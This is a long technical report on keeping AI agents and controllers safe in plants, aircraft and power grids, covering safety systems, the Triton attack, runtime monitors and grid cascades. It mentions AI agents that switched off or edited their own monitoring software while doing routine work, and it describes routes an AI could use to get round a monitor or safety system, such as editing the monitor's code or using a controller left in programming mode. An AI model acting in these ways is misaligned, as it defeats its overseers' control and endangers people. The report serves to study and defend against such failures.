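A better SIS would hardly help in the worst case. If the SIS failed only once in 10,000 demands, the accident frequency would fall by less than 1 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from times when the agent has switched the system off. That part of the risk would be as small as the original total only if the agent disabled the SIS in no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Showing that level of reliability by testing alone would take a very large number of tests.

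Giving the operator a stop that does not depend on the agent helps much more. The last two rows differ only in whether the stop still works after the agent has disabled the SIS, and this changes the result roughly ninefold. The relief valve helps even more, because it relies on a spring that the agent cannot alter. If the valve fails 1 time in 100 (another assumption), it brings the worst case back to about one accident in 99,000 years.

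If a vendor sold the same agent to a thousand similar plants, together they would have about one such accident a year, even though one in 990 years may sound tolerable to the manager of a single plant. If the layers were independent, the thousand plants would have about one a century.

The incidents of 2026 don't provide a rate against which to check the 1 per cent figure. OpenAI's agents did switch off monitoring while doing routine work, but those monitors were software that the agents could edit. The two events in the calculation may also be linked. An agent that pushes a process hard will cause more trips, and each trip gives it another reason to weaken the SIS. An average taken over quiet months could therefore be too low for days when the SIS is needed.

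Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections that they had counted as independent. Plants had the problem long before AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has mapped the causes of the 2005 Buncefield explosion. The float in the tank's gauge kept sticking, so staff used alarm clocks to time the filling. The tank's alarms took their signal from the same gauge, so a stuck float disabled them too. A separate high-level switch should have protected the tank, but it was in the wrong position, and the company that installed and maintained it had not understood how it worked. Although the switch had its own hardware, people's poor understanding of safety systems contributed to both failures.

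An AI agent could be a worse common cause of failure than a sticking float, which affects only the devices that use its signal. An agent can affect anything its account can reach, and it may search for whatever is blocking its task.

An agent can also be dangerous without tampering with anything, if it repeatedly pushes the pressure up to the trip point. PFD suits safety functions that the plant rarely needs. When trips are this frequent, the next demand will nearly always come soon after the SIS breaks, so without other protection accidents happen about as often as the SIS breaks. For functions in frequent use, IEC 61508 sets its levels in failures per hour. By itemis's figures, a SIL 2 function may fail dangerously once every 110 to 1,100 years or so. A plant should therefore investigate an agent's first few trips, even though each one ended safely.

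### The Triton attack

The worked example assumes that an agent could disable an SIS. In 2017, human attackers using malware called Triton reached one over a network at a petrochemical plant, which MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) places in Saudi Arabia. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) gives an official account of the attack.

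The attackers moved through the company's ordinary computer network and the plant's control network to the safety system and installed the Triton malware on Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. Triton altered the controllers' built-in software in memory, which gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. If the plant had then entered a dangerous state, they could have caused serious damage and deaths.

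Bugs in the Triton malware saved the plant by causing an anomaly that several of the safety controllers detected. The plant automatically went into a safe state, and investigators looking into the shutdown found the malware. The US indictment describes two emergency shutdowns, according to the announcement reproduced by CSIAC, and the FBI dates the use of Triton to June and August 2017. After the August attack, the attackers got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

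The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute, and the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges against one of its employees. The attackers designed the malware for one model of controller running particular software versions, so the attack is poor evidence that an AI agent would disable an SIS while trying to finish a task. But it shows that someone who can reach a safety system over a network may be able to alter it. An agent that already had an account on the plant network would start much closer to the SIS than the attackers did, and it might not need malware if an engineer's workstation accepted its commands.

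The FBI's recommendations for keeping intruders out would also keep an agent out. It advises plants to put the SIS on an isolated network and never to connect its engineering workstations to any other network. Where other software needs data from the SIS, a one-way gateway lets the data out and nothing back in, so an agent could read the reactor's trip limit but not change it. The controllers, which belong in locked cabinets, have a physical key switch, and the FBI wants operators' screens to show an alarm whenever the switch is left in the programming position. An agent can't turn the key, but it could exploit a switch that an engineer forgot to turn back.

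Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in June 2018. Nearly four years later, the FBI warned that plants were still using older versions of the controller. Safety equipment often stays in service for a long time, so plants will connect new AI agents to networks that contain old controllers.

### Where AI sits in a plant's network

Plant engineers use the Purdue model to group computers and devices into levels by how far they are from the physical process. The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025 lists typical uses of AI at each level.

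| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | None running here, but the sensors supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process or line | Predictive models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
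| 3 | Site-wide systems, including records of plant data | Models that predict maintenance needs or make recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that organise work or analyse data exported from the plant |

Aramco's controllers at Fadhili seem to work at about Level 2, but they adjust the process, whereas the guidance's example for that level only alerts people. The guidance also predicts that vendors will sell more "intelligent devices" with AI that can engineer and modify control. A plant might then acquire AI at Level 1 just by replacing an old controller, so CISA advises buyers to require vendors by contract to disclose AI features and let the operator switch them off.

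An agent's level shows where its software runs but not what it can change. A language model in the business network would be at Level 4, but with a password for an engineering workstation, it could perhaps rewrite the logic of a controller at Level 1. Triton's attackers also moved from the business network into the plant's control systems.

The agencies judge that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information. The guidance does not quantify either problem, and models have improved since December 2025. But before relying on a SIL 2 function, a plant must be able to show that it fails at most 1 time in 100. CISA also notes that engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input does not always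 produce the same response. A model that opened the vent valve correctly in one test could respond differently to an identical emergency.

The agencies do not rule out AI that acts on a process, but where it actively updates control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state that give a person a chance to intervene. At the reactor, an agent might vary the feed by up to 5 per cent on its own but need an operator's approval for larger changes. If the agent relied on one pressure sensor, the operator could check its proposal against another.

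Several other recommendations would make it easier to stop an agent or find out afterwards what it did. Plants should log an AI system's actions under its own identity, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. Their existing safety and emergency procedures should cover how the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. They should test the AI first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic systems, including real hardware, before using it in production. NSA (2025), one of the agencies, summarises the general approach as integrating AI only when it has clear benefits that outweigh the risks.

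The guidance is voluntary. It acknowledges that existing AI standards mostly suit office systems and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

In 2024, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. To help engineers decide what they can do in the meantime, it classifies AI by how well they can verify the technology and how the plant uses it.

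Class I covers AI, such as a simple formula with hand-set parameters, that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can make up for this with additional methods, such as further testing. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III. A large language model would probably be in Class III.

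The usage levels run from A to D. At Level A the AI is part of the safety system, and at Level B engineers use it only to develop that system. At Level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At Level D the AI has no effect on the safety function, because engineers have separated the two and constrained the AI's behaviour.

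The agent running the reactor causes 0.1 demands a year on the SIS, so it is a Level C system rather than Level D, even if it never touches the SIS. If it is also Class III, there are no known adequate methods for that combination, according to the report. A plant could probably still use the agent if it claimed no safety benefit from the agent's good behaviour. The plant could assume a high demand rate, limit how far the agent can move the feed valve and rely on conventional equipment for all of the risk reduction.

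The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows an AI system to continue learning in service at Level D. At Levels A to C it may learn only during development, because a system that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. A vendor who replaces the model behind an agent creates much the same problem, even if the new model is better on average.

BSI, Britain's standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page, Part 1 will contain requirements, whereas TR 5469 only gives information. Its scope includes AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, such as the reactor's SIS or a monitor that replaces a misbehaving controller. The listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety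 and AI systems* shows that the comment period for Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. ELISA (2026) still described the standard as a draft in June.

The second edition of IEC 61508 remains in force, and the third is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft third edition, as described in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software. A manufacturer can still apply a SIL to the hardware that runs a Class III model, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer even though the language model running on it had no safety rating.

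Nuclear plants have their own standard, IEC 61513, which IEC lists as a sector version of IEC 61508. New AI provisions in IEC 61508 would not automatically carry over to it. Even if they did, they would offer little help to an operator who wanted a language model to decide when to shut down a reactor, since the draft excludes Class III software. An agent that planned maintenance would be easier to justify, but only if it could not change the protection system's settings or test schedule. A missed test can leave a failed shutdown channel undetected until the reactor has to shut down.

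## Runtime monitors that can overrule an AI controller

A reactor's safety system can act at a fixed pressure because the strength of the vessel hardly changes. An aircraft is harder to protect because the height at which it must stop descending depends on its speed, and switching off the controller would not keep it in the air. For machines like this, engineers use a runtime monitor, a simple, verified program that watches a complex controller and switches control to a backup while the machine can still recover.

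### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, explains that Sha's Simplex architecture switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, giving the machine the features of the first and the safety of the second.

Sha illustrated the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast sorter that nobody has proved correct sorts the list first, and a simple test checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, a slow sorter that has been proved correct sorts the list again, so the final list is correct even if the fast sorter gets it wrong.

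A steering command is hard to check because it may look harmless and still make a crash unavoidable a few seconds later. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car is still within its limits because it has not hit anything, but no controller could prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish all the states that break no limit from the safe set, a smaller group of states from which the backup controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely.

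At each check, the monitor predicts the state that the AI's proposed action would produce by the next check. It then works out what would happen if the backup took over from there. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as an equation, which in words is:

*action taken = the AI's proposal, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise, the backup's action*

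If the machine starts in the safe set, this rule keeps it there. Either the AI's action leads to another safe state, or the backup takes over from the present state, which the previous check confirmed as safe. A car's backup can end by parking, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup might end by circling at a safe height.

This argument does not depend on how the AI works or whether it obeys orders, so a vendor could replace the model without anyone having to verify the monitor again.

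Runtime assurance is the broader name for Simplex and related designs. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers it as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers show that a function is safe before anyone uses it. The standard is meant for functions not built to traditional aerospace standards, which would include most AI pilots. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues discuss the revision of the earlier version, which applied only to unmanned aircraft.

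### How early the monitor has to act

Suppose an AI pilot is descending at 100 metres a second towards a minimum permitted height, the floor. The backup can pull up at 30 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds. If the monitor lets the AI continue, the aircraft will lose another 50 metres before the next check. The pull-up then takes a further 167 metres:

*height needed = speed × time between checks + speed² ÷ (2 × pull-up acceleration)*

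*= 100 × 0.5 + 100² ÷ (2 × 30) = 50 + 167 = 217 metres*

If the aircraft is 220 metres above the floor at a check, the monitor can leave the AI in control. At the next check, half a second later, the aircraft is at 170 metres, and the backup takes over and stops the descent about 3 metres above the floor. If the aircraft is at 210 metres, the monitor has to hand control to the backup immediately, because by the next check the aircraft would be at 160 metres, too low to pull up in time.

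Slower checks widen the margin by 100 metres for every extra second:

| Time between checks | Height lost before the next check | Height lost in the pull-up | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 10 m | 167 m | 177 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 50 m | 167 m | 217 m |
| 1 second | 100 m | 167 m | 267 m |
| 2 seconds | 200 m | 167 m | 367 m |
| 5 seconds | 500 m | 167 m | 667 m |

Slow response is a practical argument against using a large AI model as the monitor. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots whose models turn images and instructions into movement, reports that monitors that can reason about a scene make about one check a second, which limits their use against fast collisions. Some simpler learned detectors respond in under a tenth of a second.

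The margin also shrinks quickly at lower speeds. At 50 metres a second the aircraft needs only 67 metres, so if the AI descends gently it can fly much lower than a fixed limit of 217 metres would allow.

The calculation assumes that the AI holds its speed until the next check. If it could accelerate downward at 10 m/s² during that half-second, the monitor would have to act at 235 metres. A careful designer plans for the worst command the AI could give, because its past behaviour doesn't guarantee what it will do next.

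### What the guarantee depends on

Like a plant's safety system, the monitor needs its own sensors. If it shares the AI's altimeter and the reading is 100 metres too high, the monitor will act at a true height of 117 metres and the aircraft will drop 50 metres below the floor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled machines, warns of a similar failure, in which one out-of-date estimate of the machine's state misleads both the planner and the filter that checks it.

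The monitor must also be able to override any command to the actuators, the parts that move the machine. An AI could bypass the monitor if it had another way to control the actuators, or if it could edit the monitor's code, as OpenAI's coding agents edited the code of theirs.

Even with perfect sensors, the monitor's predictions are only as accurate as its model of the aircraft. If a heavy load cuts the available pull-up from 30 to 20 m/s², recovery takes 250 metres instead of 167. A monitor that still acts at 217 metres above the floor would let the aircraft sink at least 33 metres below it.

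Finally, the backup has to work from every state that the monitor permits. Pulling up is the wrong move for an aircraft that is upside down. If the aircraft needs a second to roll upright first, it loses another 100 metres, and the monitor has to allow for that loss.

Somebody also has to verify the monitor itself. Advocates of Simplex address this by keeping the switching logic simple and planning the backup's manoeuvres in advance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a monitor still adds cost, parts that can fail and another target for attackers. They advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

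### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence that such a system can save lives comes from aircraft with human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares an F-16's predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three orders to recover, but the student could not hear them. At about the third call, the jet's runtime monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), took over without needing a response from the student. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

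Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying into terrain accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The saves happened in ordinary service, so they are stronger evidence than a simulation. But estimating the probability of failure on demand would also require a count of the times the system should have acted and didn't.

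The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

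A monitor over an AI pilot could act earlier than one over a human pilot, since the AI has no comfort threshold. The AI's owners might still object if frequent interventions stopped it from doing its job. F-16 pilots can also turn off Auto GCAS, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system, or interrupt a recovery it has started. An AI pilot should not be able to do either.

### AI pilots and the X-62A

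The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. AI pilots began flying it in December 2022. Earlier AI pilots had won all five of their simulated dogfights against humans, but Defense News (2024) notes that they had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

In September 2023 the AI-flown X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, kept the results classified. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. The flights are therefore good evidence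 that the AI had learned to fly within the rules, but they provide less evidence about how well the override works.

The same aircraft later tested an automatic monitor. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flights in September 2024 with a human at the controls, whom they had told to try to break the limits. Their monitor, Guardrails, does not switch abruptly to the backup. It blends the two sets of commands:

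*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command*

λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. The backup was a level 180-degree turn.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights. In one test, it kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb and dive past the altitude limits. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to bank into forbidden airspace, and the jet flew along the boundary instead. The monitor was less successful at keeping the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load exceeded these limits by fractions of a g because the software used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth. Singletary heads a company that develops such monitors, although the Air Force's test pilot school took part in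 the flights.

Neither campaign tested an AI pilot and an automatic monitor together in flight. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined them in a simulation of the X-62A. In principle it makes no difference whether a human or an AI is flying, and a human who is trying to break the limits may be a harder test than an AI that isn't. But an AI could change its commands faster than any human pilot could, or in patterns that no human pilot would try.

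### The Boeing 737 MAX

A function that can overrule the pilot can also cause an accident. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which moved the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down when the nose seemed too high. It took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off. The pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, but it started again about five seconds after they let go. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

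MCAS was not a full Simplex monitor, because it did not check whether its own action would leave the aircraft recoverable. Pushing the nose down can prevent a stall at high altitude but is dangerous near the ground. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once for each high reading, and limits its force so that pilots can always overcome it.

The designers of Auto GCAS worried about this kind of failure, in which a faulty navigation system could make the jet roll upside down and pull into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, and a competent pilot is normally there to carry on. If an AI were flying, the same rule would leave it unsupervised just when the sensors had become unreliable. It would probably be safer to hand control to a person or to a backup that can fly without the failed sensor. Using three sensors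 would also help, because a disagreement between two reveals a fault but not which sensor is wrong.

### Monitors for language-model agents

Researchers have started to put similar checks between language models and machines, but most of these systems lack some part of the Simplex design. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that systems built on large AI models increasingly have layers of safety checks but typically have no certified operating region or verified fallback.

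The agent in *Narrow and Deep* (2026) works with commercial equipment that dries air for industrial use. When the agent is allowed to change settings, every command must pass through the same fixed code, which checks that the setting is on an approved list, that the new value is within range and that no person has changed the plant's settings recently. The code also limits the size of each step and the total change per hour. Unlike a Simplex monitor, it does not predict the plant's future state. Small, slow steps are probably an adequate substitute in a plant whose air changes gradually, but they would not protect an aircraft in a dive. If the code refuses a command, the plant's conventional controller can keep using the old setting.

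In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), a language model plans a drone's whole flight in advance. Separate software then checks each movement, correcting any height outside a set range and cancelling any movement that would cross a boundary around the take-off point. The researchers tested the system in a simulator with 108 instructions, eight of them designed to violate safety limits, and did not attempt to measure a failure rate. The software checks only height and distance, so the drone could still hit an obstacle that appeared inside the boundary after the model made its plan.

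*TwinGridShield* (2026) comes closer to Simplex. Its agent proposes actions on a power grid but has no credentials for the equipment. A monitor runs each proposal through a model of the grid and releases it only if the result stays within set limits. The guarantee requires that every request pass through the monitor, that the equipment carry out only released commands, and that the model predict the relevant quantities exactly. Engineers know how to meet the first two conditions with access control, but exact prediction is much harder for a real grid.

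### Hazards that no physical limit describes

A monitor can keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude because it can compare the aircraft's altitude with a fixed number. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) separates hazards of this kind from those that depend on what a situation means. An agent that diagnoses the wrong illness may prescribe a normal dose of the wrong drug, and a weapon can strike the wrong target while staying inside its permitted area. To catch these errors, the monitor would have to determine the right diagnosis or target. A program that could do that would be about as complex as the agent and as hard to verify.

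Engineers can turn some of these hazards into simple rules. *Physical AI* gives unsafe chemical mixing as an example of a hazard that depends on context. A laboratory could give its robot's monitor a list of chemicals that must never go into the same flask, but the list would not help if a bottle had the wrong label. The survey describes extending safety claims beyond collisions and forces as an open challenge.

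Other researchers have an AI model write the rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) uses a language model that attackers cannot reach to turn general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings. Conventional logic then corrects any plan that conflicts with them. Under deliberate attacks, the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out fell from over 92 per cent to below 3 per cent. If the attacks were demands on a plant's safety function, a failure rate close to 3 per cent would still qualify only for SIL 1.

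*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a monitor on examples of failure that people have labelled, so that it can recognise hazards that are hard to write down. The monitor can cover more hazards this way, but engineers can no longer verify it line by line as they could a simple program.

The backup has a similar problem. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes a robot trained to keep holding a wine bottle when placing it on a rack is prohibited. Holding on is a sensible safe state, since a robot that lost power might drop the bottle. But the robot learns this backup together with its ordinary tasks, so a fault in the training could affect both.

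## Power grids and driverless cars: when stopping is itself dangerous

Most equipment on a power grid protects itself by disconnecting, but the grid collapses if too much equipment disconnects at once. Driverless cars have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Stopping usually protects the passengers from a crash, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. An order to stop can therefore do damage on a grid or a road even if an AI agent obeys it immediately.

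### How a grid protects itself

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to generate almost exactly as much as customers are using. Protection relays guard the grid's individual parts by measuring current, voltage or frequency and opening a circuit breaker when the reading passes a set limit. If a tree falls on a power line, the relays at each end cut the line off in a fraction of a second, before the current can damage it. Generators have their own relays, which disconnect them when the voltage or frequency goes far enough out of range to harm them.

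A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. The large generators on a European grid turn in step and produce a current that alternates at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). If a power station disconnects, customers keep drawing the same power, and the remaining generators make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation. They slow down, and the frequency falls until other stations raise their output. If it falls too far, normally to 49 Hz in continental Europe, relays automatically disconnect whole districts to bring demand down to what the remaining stations can supply, which is called load shedding.

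How fast the frequency starts to fall depends on how much power the grid has lost and how much energy its generators store:

*initial fall per second = f₀ × lost power ÷ (2 × inertia constant × system size)*

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, and the system size is the combined rating of the generators that are running. The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotation could supply that full rating. Suppose a 50 GW system with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 1,500 MW, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor:

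*50 × 1,500 ÷ (2 × 4 × 50,000) = 0.19 Hz per second*

If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in about five seconds. A calculation from the stored energy gives the same result. The generators hold 4 × 50 = 200 gigawatt-seconds. Rotational energy depends on the square of the speed, so slowing by 2 per cent, from 50 to 49 Hz, releases about 4 per cent of the energy, or 8 gigawatt-seconds. That covers a shortfall of 1.5 GW for a little over five seconds.

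| System size | Inertia constant | Power lost | Initial fall | Time to reach 49 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | 4 s | 1,500 MW | 0.19 Hz per second | 5.3 s |
| 50 GW | 2 s | 1,500 MW | 0.38 Hz per second | 2.7 s |
| 50 GW | 4 s | 3,000 MW | 0.38 Hz per second | 2.7 s |
| 10 GW | 4 s | 1,500 MW | 0.94 Hz per second | 1.1 s |

The inertia constant tends to fall as solar panels, which have no heavy rotor, replace steam turbines. Even in the slowest of these cases, an operator could not read the alarm, decide what to do and give an order in time, so grids leave the response to automatic devices.

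Protective relays can also spread a failure, even when each one works correctly. When a relay disconnects a generator to protect its turbine from low frequency, the grid loses more power and the frequency falls faster, which may push the next generator past its limit.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours. Forty-nine experts from Europe's grid operators and regulators conducted the official inquiry. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by the operators' association, ENTSO-E, describes the collapse as Europe's first blackout caused by high voltage rather than a shortage of power.

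Grid equipment exchanges reactive power with the lines, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose for all the others.

In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 an overvoltage relay near Granada disconnected a transformer carrying 355 MW. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz supplying another 727 MW disconnected, and within about two more seconds the grid had lost a further 928 MW. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

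Some of these relays tripped when they should not have. According to Power Magazine, the panel found plants with overvoltage limits below the required level, and others that disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. The rules also left hardly any margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

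Load shedding worked as designed but could not help. Carbon Brief reports that it began as the frequency dropped towards 48 Hz, when the rising voltage was already causing generators to disconnect. Disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise it. The panel's simulations suggest that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid either.

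People were also too slow. Spain's operators had to switch shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58 per cent of this capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest. The operator had also ordered another power station in the south to start, but that took an hour and a half (Government of Spain, 2025). The panel now recommends switching the reactors automatically.

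None of the causes the panel identified involves AI, and the Spanish government's investigation found no evidence of a cyberattack. The panel could not answer some questions, including why 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants disconnected or cut their output in the minute before the Granada trip.

The blackout still matters for AI agents, because the wrong relay settings looked harmless at each plant. Suppose an agent's job is to prevent damage at a solar farm. It might lower the farm's overvoltage limit, and the owner might well approve, since the change makes the farm's own equipment safer. If agents at a hundred farms did the same, all the farms could disconnect during a disturbance they should have withstood, even though no agent had ignored an order.

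### Switching off data centres

A sudden loss of demand raises a grid's frequency and voltage. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, says the event occurred in Dominion Energy's territory in Virginia.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explains what happened in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A lightning arrestor failed on a transmission line. Relays cleared the fault correctly, but the controls then tried several times to reconnect the line, as designed, and caused five more faults. Each one made the voltage dip for less than a tenth of a second.

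Under their own rules, many of the data centres switched to backup power after three such dips within a minute and stayed on it until somebody reconnected them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. The grid is so large that its frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 Hz, but the local voltage reached 7 per cent above normal and operators had to bring it down.

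A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a line failed in Northern Virginia and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest it has experienced. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid suffered no significant harm, but the disconnections spread much as the Iberian cascade did. Enforceable rules on how large a disturbance data centres must withstand are not due until 2027.

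A common suggestion for stopping a dangerous AI system is to cut the power to its data centres. If the system ran in several large centres in one region, cutting them all off at once could disturb the grid as both of these events did. It also might not stop the AI. The data centres in Virginia kept running on their own generators, so a utility that cut their grid supply would only have switched them to backup power. Somebody would have to shut down the backup too, or halt the computers directly. NERC advises grid operators to agree with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect, and an emergency shutdown plan could set a similar pace for disconnecting.

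### Where an AI agent could work on a grid

How far people can supervise an AI agent on a grid depends mainly on how fast its part of the grid changes.

| Event | Time involved | What has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Each fault on the Virginia line, 2024 | 0.04 to 0.07 seconds | Protection relays |
| Fall to 49 Hz in the worked example | 5 seconds | Automatic reserves, then load shedding |
| Granada trip to loss of step, 2025 | 22 seconds | Automatic voltage control, which Spain had too little of |
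| Rebalancing after the Virginia event, 2026 | 9 minutes | Control-room operators |
| Starting an extra power station in Spain, 2025 | 90 minutes | Operators and station staff |
| Warning of a generator failure | 30 days | Maintenance planners |

The last row comes from a fictional example by CISA and its partner agencies, in which a company considers using AI to predict when an industrial generator will fail. The worst outcome the example lists is replacing equipment too early. The agencies recommend giving such a system read-only access to plant data. If the system ignored an order to stop, the company might waste money on parts, but the generator would keep running.

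When AI runs closer to the equipment, as with the small load-balancing models in some local controllers, a person has little opportunity to approve each step. The agencies describe these models for infrastructure in general, which doesn't show that any particular grid works this way. CISA also warns that AI may not meet the equipment's strict timing requirements, and that linking actions more tightly can raise the risk of a cascading failure.

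Stopping an agent that controls many generators should not cut all their output at once. Suppose one agent sets the output of 300 solar farms, each producing 5 MW. If a stop command made every farm drop to zero, the grid would lose 1,500 MW, as in the worked example. It would be safer for each farm to hold its present output until a conventional controller took over. The relays at each farm should stay active throughout, and the agent should have no access to their settings.

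### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car's equivalent of a safe state is the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a stable, stopped condition that a driver or automated system brings the vehicle to when the trip can't continue. The right place to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. In examples from Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop where it is.

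The definition puts few limits on where the car may stop. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for years for a minimum standard for these stops. Without one, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane may still meet the definition. If that car is waiting for remote help where a human driver would have carried on, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, in which a person has to be ready to take over.

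Accident statistics may not show the problem either. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on draft United Nations rules, notes that manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach the condition but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) accepts that slowing or stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash, but calls for rethinking safety frameworks built mainly around avoiding collisions.

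### The San Francisco outage of December 2025

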